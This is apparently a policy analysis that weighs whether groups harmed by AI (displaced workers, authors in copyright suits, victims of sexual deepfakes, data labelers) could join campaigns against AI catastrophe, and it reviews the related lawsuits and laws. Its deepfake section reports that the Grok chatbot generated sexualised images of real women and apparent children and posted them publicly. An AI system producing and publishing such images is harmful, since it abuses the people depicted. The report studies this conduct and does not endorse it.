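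Weingarten may be an example of a leader whose concern about jobs carried over to catastrophe. In April she appeared with Sanders at an event about jobs. By September she was saying that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Other events could explain the change equally well, since the warnings by Anthropic researchers and the Hugging Face hack came in between or at about the same time. Her December article cites warnings from people who build the systems, and mentions workers' economic security as one of several things neglected in the AI race.

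Unions and safety groups have already worked together on less ambitious requests. The AFL-CIO, the AFT and the Communications Workers of America signed a letter urging Congress to act on AI, which the Economic Policy Institute published. The Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, which both work on catastrophe risk, signed it too. The AFL-CIO also objects to politicians who want to shield the industry from liability and government oversight. Such a shield could remove protections against catastrophe, such as California's SB 53.

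### Whether replacement leads to loss of control

The best argument that displaced workers' claims can carry concern about catastrophe starts with why ordinary people have any power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, quit or refuse an order, so those in charge must take some account of them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence little by little.

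Employers replace staff once AI is cheaper, because rivals that do so can undercut them. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, so governments rely more on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to workers. Managers and officials also hand decisions to AI, since an organisation that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. None of this requires an AI system to rebel. By the time people want to reverse the process, they have no labour to withhold, and machines do many of the jobs from which people could have reversed it.

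On this account, a dismissal and a permanent loss of human control are early and late stages of one process. Transformer likewise calls loss of control and gradual disempowerment "natural extensions" of job displacement and concentrated power. This connection would give campaigners a reason to talk about jobs, and their own members could accept it because the campaigners would still be talking about catastrophe.

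The argument holds only if AI does nearly all the work that people are now paid for. Earlier machines eliminated occupations, yet workers found others and kept their votes. The process would begin with a shortage of junior jobs, but an ordinary hiring slowdown also produces one. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their rulers need little from the public. Many of those governments are repressive, though Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the public's loss of economic leverage, at least for a time. The argument also leaves out some of the worst outcomes, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, which could happen in a country with full employment.

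A more practical objection is that workers may settle for a share of the gains. If every adult owned shares in AI companies, as Altman proposed, a faster rollout would mean larger payments, and a pause would cost voters money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982, and it is an unlikely place to find opposition to drilling. Construction unions already have a similar financial interest in the expansion of AI.

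Believers in gradual disempowerment can fairly reply that a dividend would replace workers' income but not their leverage. People who live on a payment can't strike, and a government that no longer needs them could cut the payment. But union negotiators whose members are about to lose their homes may reasonably take the money. A campaign could ask allied union members whether they would prefer a guaranteed share of AI profits or a law requiring independent tests of new models.

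### Workers as an anchor

Displaced workers do only moderately well on test 1 (identifiable people already harmed). A campaign can find someone whose employer said AI had replaced them and honestly tell their story. It can't do the same for young people whom nobody hired, and it shouldn't present Challenger's total as a count of victims.

Displaced workers do worst on test 2, which is whether an AI company's decision is to blame. Campaigners could direct anger at the employers, but outrage at Procter & Gamble would have little effect on how OpenAI trains its models.

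Test 3 requires a group that is organised and willing to speak. Unions have staff, money and lobbyists, but they mostly speak for people who still have jobs. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a laid-off programmer usually doesn't. Union leaders don't always speak for their members, either. Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) reports that some members are resisting union officials who embrace AI. Safety campaigners have yet to take up jobs as an issue. AI-generated pictures of a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 showed a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, but the real signs that Transformer quotes were about computer chips and a pause.

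Many people sympathise with displaced workers (test 4), but their sympathy may be shallow, since most people expect AI to destroy jobs and few have done anything about it. Employers can also readily argue that they must automate or lose to competitors who do.

Displaced workers pass test 5, a shared cause, if the gradual disempowerment argument is right. A campaigner who rejects that argument can make only the weaker point that the same companies are responsible for both job losses and catastrophic risk.

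Most of what workers ask for scores low on remedy overlap (test 6). Notice rules don't directly reduce risk, a tax on automation might slow investment slightly, and public shareholdings could speed it up. Limits on deployment help somewhat because they keep people in positions where they can intervene. Weingarten's pause would easily pass the test, so the most useful thing a safety group could do with unions is to persuade other unions to adopt it as policy.

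The claim is likely to last (test 7). No court can settle it, and each improvement in AI could add new claimants, although a strong job market would make the complaint less urgent. Contracts may satisfy one occupation at a time, but SAG-AFTRA kept pressing AI companies after its own deal and later won limits on the use of actors' likenesses in the video app Sora.

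## Artists and authors suing over training data

Unlike most displaced workers, artists and authors have a legal claim against the companies that build AI. Many also fear for their income, but they are suing because companies have already copied their work to train AI models without asking. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 90 American copyright suits against AI companies by March 2026, up from 65 three months earlier.

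### The claim and the defence

Developers train chatbots on vast amounts of text, and image generators on vast numbers of captioned pictures. They first copy these works onto their own machines, often from the open web and sometimes from "shadow libraries", websites such as Library Genesis that distribute pirated books. The plaintiffs say this copying broke American law, which gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their work. Owners who registered a work in time can claim up to $150,000 for it if the infringement was wilful, without proving they lost any money.

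The companies' defence is fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes, such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. Most of the argument in the AI cases is about purpose and market. It helps a company if its use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Evidence of lost sales or licence fees helps the authors.

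Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on this defence in the same week of June 2025. In one case, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic. Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup allowed. By his reasoning, a company can train on any book it has bought, even if the author objects.

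Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. As PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains, he found Meta's use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. But he suggested that later plaintiffs could win with a theory lawyers call market dilution. A model can produce endless books that compete with the ones it was trained on, which could hurt authors even if none of those books copied theirs.

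### Where the cases stand

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over piracy, and in July 2025 he let the three authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The final class covered about 482,000 books, so damages could have exceeded $70 billion at the legal maximum. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on 20 July 2026 and rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of the books. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but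 kept its models.

John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several other writers opted out of the Anthropic settlement. In December 2025 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025), they chose not to bring a class action because they didn't want to settle "for pennies on the dollar". The maximum legal damages per book are fifty times what the Anthropic class receives. The case against OpenAI is now a separate suit.

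In May 2026 the novelist Scott Turow and five publishers (Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill) sued Meta in New York. They say it pirated millions of works to train its Llama models. Meta told Reuters that courts had rightly found that such training can be fair use, and that it would fight the suit aggressively.

The authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, also in New York, is further along. Both sides finished their written arguments on fair use in November, and the judge will now schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). The authors' expert got 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books. Microsoft answers that the logs of its Copilot assistant showed no such copying for 202 titles, and that print sales of 125 of the books fell more slowly after ChatGPT appeared than before. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales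 of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports both sets of figures. Microsoft's sales figures are weak evidence against market dilution because the 125 books all date from before 2017. Sales of old books tend to level off anyway, and a large number of AI-written novels would mostly hurt new ones.

The visual artists have waited longest. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway as a defendant. Judge William Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can represent a class and whether he can decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date.

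According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, only one American appeal court has ruled on AI training and fair use. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in each judgment. The start-up Ross Intelligence paid contractors to turn thousands of headnotes into practice questions for its legal search engine. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing judgments.

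Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) makes that case for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad fair use, calls the decision wrong and a disservice to the doctrine. The ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but 56 of the 65 suits counted in December 2025 began in California or New York. The question therefore remained open in late 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

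### What makes the group strong

Authors easily pass test 1 (identifiable people already harmed). The settlement website lets anyone check whether a book is on the list, and no other group of claimants has such an exact record. But the injury is harder to feel than to document, since a novelist whose book helped train a chatbot may have noticed no change in her life until a lawyer wrote to her.

They do just as well on test 2, which asks whether an AI company's decision is to blame. The developer alone chose to copy the books. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought them but preferred to steal them, to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The lawsuit made that remark public. In the New York case, a magistrate judge ruled in October 2025 that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege over discussions of why it deleted two sets of books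 obtained from Library Genesis.

On test 3, writers and artists already have organisations that speak for them. The Authors Guild is a party to the New York case. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. In October 2024 more than 10,000 people, many of them well-known writers, actors and musicians, signed a statement saying that unlicensed training "must not be permitted". Experienced law firms have also taken up the cases, and some represent authors against several companies at once. But the firms' interests can differ from their clients'. In November 2025 the judge overseeing the Anthropic settlement warned one firm that it would be unethical to promise authors a separate suit and then back out.

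Public sympathy (test 4) is probably weaker. Many people use AI to write and draw, and some will think that a model learns from books much as they do. The plaintiffs include Disney, Warner Brothers and Elsevier, and few people would protest on their behalf. Authors are also divided, because many rely on fair use when they quote and borrow. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) explains that the Authors Alliance filed a brief against the market dilution theory because it fears that a rule made for AI would soon apply to human writers.

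The grievance should last for several years (test 7). Anthropic had downloaded millions of files, but the settlement covered only 482,000 books, which left many authors with nothing. The Supreme Court could still end the dispute. A ruling for the companies would leave most authors without a claim, and after a ruling for the authors, the companies would probably buy licences.

### Licences and the destruction of models

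A campaign to prevent AI catastrophe gains little if the claimants win money (test 6, remedy overlap). The $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid was about 12 percent of the $13 billion it raised from investors in September 2025 alone. A licence fee would cost a large company little compared with its spending on chips, but it could keep a university or a small start-up from training a competitive model. Fewer developers might be easier to supervise, but campaigners who fear that a few companies will hold too much power would count the smaller field as a loss. Developers in countries with looser copyright rules might also pay nothing.

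The plaintiffs' legal strategy also points towards licences. In its brief in the New York case, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for AI training licences already exist. This helps the plaintiffs show market harm, because a company that copies for free deprives the owner of a fee. But it also implies that owners will accept training at the right price. Judges rarely order a defendant to stop if money would repair the harm, so proving that the market works makes it harder for the plaintiffs to win anything but money.

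Copyright law allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked for the destruction of every model that incorporated its articles. Consumer protection law provides a loose precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures.

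An order like that probably depends on whether a model counts as a copy of the works it was trained on. Orrick has let the visual artists pursue the theory that an image generator contains "compressed copies" of their pictures. In November 2025 London's High Court rejected a similar argument from the photo agency Getty Images, and that same month a Munich court accepted one about song lyrics. The 437 passages from the New York case are relevant because it is easier to argue that a model contains a book if it can reproduce the text.

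If an American judge ordered a company to destroy its models, the company would have to retrain them on licensed or public-domain work. Retraining might delay it by months and would use some of the computing power it had meant for more capable models. But its rivals would carry on, and nobody could recall copies of a model that the public had already downloaded, as millions of people have with Llama. A company facing such an order would pay a very large sum to avoid it. The plaintiffs would then have to choose between the money and the order, and most of them sued because they wanted to be paid.

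### The dispute over AB 2013

Disclosure is the remedy on which artists and catastrophe campaigners have come closest to working together. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

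The law doesn't require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator can't use it to find out for certain whether a company used one of her drawings. OpenAI's summary names broad categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. The law also sets no penalties of its own, though the state could probably enforce it under its unfair competition law.

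Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued California three days before the law took effect. According to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), the company says that its datasets are trade secrets, that the law would destroy their value without compensation, and that consumers care how well a chatbot works, not what went into it. It also argues that the law is too vague and that making a company publish such a summary compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. The company appealed, and at the hearing on 18 November one appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal court had not ruled by 28 November.

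The outcome depends on how strictly the judges examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling reason and a rule closely tailored to it, and few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California wants the lenient test that courts use for factual product labels. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the case worries people who care little about copyright. If the court applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and struck it down, companies could use the same argument against California's SB 53, which requires reports on catastrophic risk, and against similar laws in New York and Illinois. The ruling would not bind courts in those states, but judges there would probably take it seriously. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, compared the lawsuit to an existential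 risk because it is unlikely to succeed but would be very damaging if it did.

In July 2026 the legal nonprofit LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) filed a brief supporting the law on behalf of itself and 28 others. They included child-safety groups such as Fairplay and the Heat Initiative, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the voice actors' association NAVA, and Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families suing chatbot makers. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which work on the dangers of advanced AI, also joined, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) gives each group its own reason to support the law. Artists care whether developers pay for training data, and parents care whether a chatbot learned from child abuse images.

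This is frame bridging, and it worked without anybody changing their message. But NAVA is the only creative workers' organisation listed in LASST's announcement, so the alliance includes few of the artists and authors who are suing. A shared brief is also weak evidence of what the organisations' members would support, as are the signatures on the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

The information disclosed under AB 2013 would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The closest link comes from another brief, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Its signatories, who include prominent AI researchers, warn that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", in which a model's training data includes the questions used to test it, making its scores misleading. People who test models for dangerous abilities need to know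 about such contamination, but none of the law's twelve topics covers it. AB 2013 therefore has low remedy overlap as a source of information but much higher overlap as a legal precedent.

### What artists say about catastrophe

Some prominent artists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The British actor Stephen Fry said in 2023 that someone had used AI to clone his voice from his Harry Potter audiobooks and narrate a documentary without his consent. In 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, as did Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Fry would be a natural spokesman for a campaign about both present harms and catastrophe. But he isn't suing anyone, and he spoke about the risks of AI before he described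 the cloning, so his case is not clear evidence that being harmed by AI leads people to worry about catastrophe.

Concern about AI catastrophe and concern about training data can be far apart. The film director James Cameron, who made *The Terminator* and has warned for years about AI in weapons, joined the board of Stability AI in 2024, one of the companies the visual artists are suing.

Other writers think talk of catastrophe helps the companies. The science fiction author Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that technology executives imagine a ruthless superintelligence because their own companies pursue growth ruthlessly. The journalist Brian Merchant, who often writes about illustrators and other workers threatened by AI, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that apocalyptic warnings work as advertising because they make the product seem powerful enough to be worth buying. These critics want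 attention on what the companies are doing now, and a campaign that opened with extinction could immediately lose their support.

A catastrophe campaigner who tells the public that AI systems may soon outthink everyone sounds more like the defendants in these lawsuits than the plaintiffs. To win on fair use, a company wants the judge to see its model as something remarkable and new that learned from books instead of storing them. Alsup accepted this view and compared training to the way a reader learns to write. Artists often reply that a model only recombines stolen work. The conflict is smaller under the market dilution theory, because authors then lose more as the models improve.

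The two sides could agree that AI companies ignore rules that slow them down. Amodei's "slog" remark and the Raines' allegations about rushed testing both support this. But the artists only partly pass test 5, which requires a shared cause. If companies felt less pressure to beat their rivals, they might both buy their books and test their models for longer. But paying for books alone would give authors most of what they want and leave the models just as dangerous.

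## People targeted by sexual deepfakes

Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake may hear about it from a colleague or classmate who saw it first, whereas a novelist may never notice that a company has trained a model on her book. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99 percent of deepfake victims. It also cites research linking threats to publish such material to higher odds of suicide attempts and self-harm.

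For years the abuse took place mainly on obscure "nudify" apps and websites. According to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, it became much more mainstream in 2025, when Google, OpenAI and xAI updated their image tools in ways that let users sexualise photographs of real people. xAI also connected its tool to X, the social network it owned.

### The Grok scandal

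In December 2025 xAI let everyone on X generate images with its chatbot, Grok, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. People soon used it to make sexual images of women and children, and Grok's account posted them publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour during 24 hours in early January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). At that rate, the total over 11 days would be about 1.8 million. Neither estimate measures how many people were affected. One Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 images of her alone.

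*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Elon Musk first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users. On 8 January xAI restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers, but Oh still counted more than 1,500 harmful images an hour. A week later X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026).

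By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. Japan opened one too, and Canada widened an existing one. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, when an official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced it. Attorneys general from 35 American states and territories wrote to xAI to demand better safeguards.

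The fixes were incomplete. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Regulators have also been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no finding by mid-October, and the Commission's case was still open in early December.

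### Whether the user or the company is to blame

xAI blames its users. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and X replied that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. xAI had already sued one user itself. It says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. But the center found that about 90 percent of xAI's reports gave the police too little information to act on. Many other companies file such reports, because the law doesn't require them to include more.

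The people suing xAI say it made the images. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued in November. She argues that a user's prompt is only a request, and that xAI's software produced the images of her and xAI's own account posted them. If a court agrees, xAI may lose the protection from liability that websites have for their users' posts.

Two proposed class actions make similar claims. A South Carolina woman filed the first in January, and three other people have since joined her. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), she claims that Google and OpenAI filter sexual material out of their training data and xAI does not. If she is right, xAI chose not to use an available safeguard.

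The second is the suit by five Jane Does over images of them as minors. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, allege that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, also put growth ahead of safety. Stability had removed explicit material from the training data for one version, and users complained. The lawyers say the company dropped the stronger restrictions from its next release. Academic researchers found that the restricted version was much less popular than the versions before and after it.

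In this suit, xAI and Stability share the blame with the people who made the images. According to the Wyoming woman's lawyer, investigators told her that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. Stricter safeguards at xAI would therefore have made his abuse harder, but he might have found another tool. The January scandal is a much stronger case on test 2 (whether a company's decision is to blame), because Grok's account published the images and xAI could have switched the feature off on the first day.

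### Claimants who need to stay anonymous

All four people in the first class action are suing under pseudonyms. xAI wanted their names made public, but in July a federal judge found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

xAI also tried to move the case. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas, a district that doesn't include the company's headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "basically" a form of judge shopping. xAI said that three of the plaintiffs had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use X. Their lawyers replied that one had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes. In September Judge Casey Pitts refused to move or pause the case, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused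 Or Transferred* reports. Three other judges in his district had enforced the Texas clause, so later claimants with X accounts may not be as lucky.

Anonymity makes it harder to use these claimants as the public face of a campaign. Reporters want an interview and a photograph, and opponents can fairly say they can't check the story. But naming a victim may send people looking for the images, and a campaign can't undo that. Anonymity may also hurt a campaign less than campaigners expect, since Maier, Wong and Feldman found that naming a victim made no difference to how much people gave.

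Some victims speak publicly. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned under her own name for a federal law on deepfakes, and Al-Khatahtbeh is suing under hers. Parents can also speak, as the mother of one of the Jane Does has done through her lawyers. People targeted by deepfakes therefore do better on test 3 (a group organised and willing to speak) than one would think from the court papers. But a campaign on catastrophe would ask a young woman to become known for one of the worst things that has happened to her, partly for the sake of a danger she may never have thought about. It should ask only adults, and only after telling them exactly what the campaign wants.

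### What the laws require

Politicians have been more united on sexual deepfakes than on almost anything else in AI. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 in 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Only one Minnesota legislator opposed the state's ban on nudification tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026). These votes are good evidence for test 4, public sympathy, as is the survey in which Californians ranked deepfakes as their top concern about AI.

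| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish images, and platforms that host users' posts | Not knowingly publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force. The removal duty began in May 2026 |
| Offence of creating intimate deepfakes (UK) | Individuals | Not create or request such an image of an adult without consent | In force since February 2026 |
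| Online Safety Act (UK) | Platforms | Limit the spread of illegal intimate images and remove them quickly | In force |
| Nudification ban (Minnesota) | Websites and software developers | Not let users generate realistic fake nudes of identifiable people | Suspended since October |
| AI Act amendment (EU) | Companies that supply AI systems | Build in adequate safeguards against such images | In force since 2 December |

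Several of these measures predate the scandal. Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and Parliament passed the British offence a month later, though ministers brought it into force only after the scandal. In January 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue over such images.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can investigate what people share on X, but it still can't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

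The American takedown law requires little of AI developers, and companies such as Meta and Snap supported it. xAI has fought Minnesota's law, which applies to developers, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 images could owe $50 billion, and argued that the law violates free speech because it might cover satire and pictures of shirtless men. A district judge twice refused to block the law, but a federal appeal court suspended it on 2 October in a one-sentence order while xAI appeals.

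### Whether concern would reach advanced AI

The Grok scandal is an example of a company releasing a new capability with weak safeguards and repairing it only under pressure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under EU law mentions Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people, although an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using the chatbot by the end of the year.

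The 35 attorneys general told xAI that a company investing tens of billions of dollars in powerful AI must devote enough attention and resources to preventing widespread harm. Campaigners on catastrophe could use this argument almost unchanged. The European Commission is also investigating whether X should have assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before adding them to the platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A fine for skipping that step would be a useful precedent for anyone who wants companies to test dangerous models before release.

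One reasonable objection is that xAI offered a "spicy mode" in 2025, so its weak safeguards against sexual images were at least partly a commercial choice about what to allow. A company can be lax about sexual content and strict about biological weapons. Researchers could compare how well each developer's models resist both kinds of request. If the same developers do badly on both, that would support the idea that general neglect of safety causes both failures. Until someone makes this comparison, people targeted by deepfakes only partly pass test 5, a cause shared with catastrophe risk.

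The tools behind much of the abuse also make it harder to carry these victims' claims over to concern about catastrophe. Many nudify apps rely on small models or on models like Stable Diffusion, whose developers have released the weights for anyone to download. All of these tools would stay in use if developers stopped training more powerful systems. Even a perfectly enforced ban on nudify apps would not address a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

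Open release is nevertheless a danger common to sexual deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it, see how they use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. If the Jane Does persuade a court that Stability is liable for what others did with its models, developers would have a reason to think harder before releasing the weights of a model with more dangerous abilities. Such liability would also meet opposition. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which has campaigned against sexual deepfakes, argues that open-source developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable for misuse by others.

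Test 6, remedy overlap, gives mixed results. Al-Khatahtbeh wants a court to make xAI filter prompts, check images before they appear, remove reported images within 72 hours and certify that it has complied. Companies use similar filters to block requests for help with weapons, but her order would cover only sexual images. The EU's new rule is more promising, since it bars a company from putting a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against a particular misuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Legislators could write the same rule for help with biological weapons. Such a rule may be hard to enforce, though. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the biggest nudify sites still online on the day the EU's rule took effect.

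Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that the EU passed the ban in the same package that delayed its rules on high-risk AI. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the scandal, which suggests the ban wasn't meant as a diversion, even though it let lawmakers announce something popular while weakening something broader. The delayed rules mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so campaigners on other present harms had the most to lose. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which address catastrophe, kept their timetable.

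The one possible example of carry-over among officials is California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who investigated xAI over the Grok images and later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. As with Brenna Bird in Iowa, though, the attack alone may have been reason enough.

The claim will probably last (test 7), because the tools are already in circulation and new victims will keep appearing. But as the laws take effect, legislators may start to see each new case as a matter for police and regulators.

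## Data labelers and content moderators

The filters that stop an image generator from producing child abuse material depend on people who have looked at such material and labelled it. The safeguards that the families suing OpenAI want also depend on this kind of work. If a court ordered chatbots to refuse every conversation about suicide methods, somebody would have to read and sort examples of those conversations. Some of the people who do this work say it has made them ill, and others say contractors cheated them of pay.

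### From the AI company to the worker

Data labelers, whom companies also call annotators, taskers or contributors, do several jobs. They write answers for a chatbot to imitate, and they choose the better of two answers. A developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. Some labelers try to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers so that the developer can correct it, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*. Content moderators decide which posts a social network should remove.

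AI companies seldom employ data labelers and content moderators directly. *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes how Meta sends moderation and labeling to outsourcing firms and online work platforms. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* reports that moderators in Nairobi worked with a Swiss nonprofit to trace the outsourcing chain and found that it ended with clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

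In the best-known case, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid the outsourcing firm Sama to have Kenyan workers label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, so that a filter could learn to recognise them. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, but the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama ended the work in early 2022. By 2026 one of OpenAI's suppliers was Mercor, an American start-up that also provides workers to Anthropic and Meta. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that a suit filed that May accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers.

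### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi in May 2022. He says he earned about $2.20 an hour to review posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job advertisement contained no warning about such content. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". In early 2023 Sama stopped moderating for Meta and more than 180 people lost their jobs, which led to a second suit, this one over unfair dismissal.

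*In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator, formerly a university science teacher, who recognised friends in the material he was reviewing within weeks of starting. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had assessed 144 of the moderators in the dismissal case and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 percent. The assessments covered volunteers and were made for the lawsuit, so they don't show how common the illness is among all moderators. They are still stronger evidence of injury than most claimants against AI companies have.

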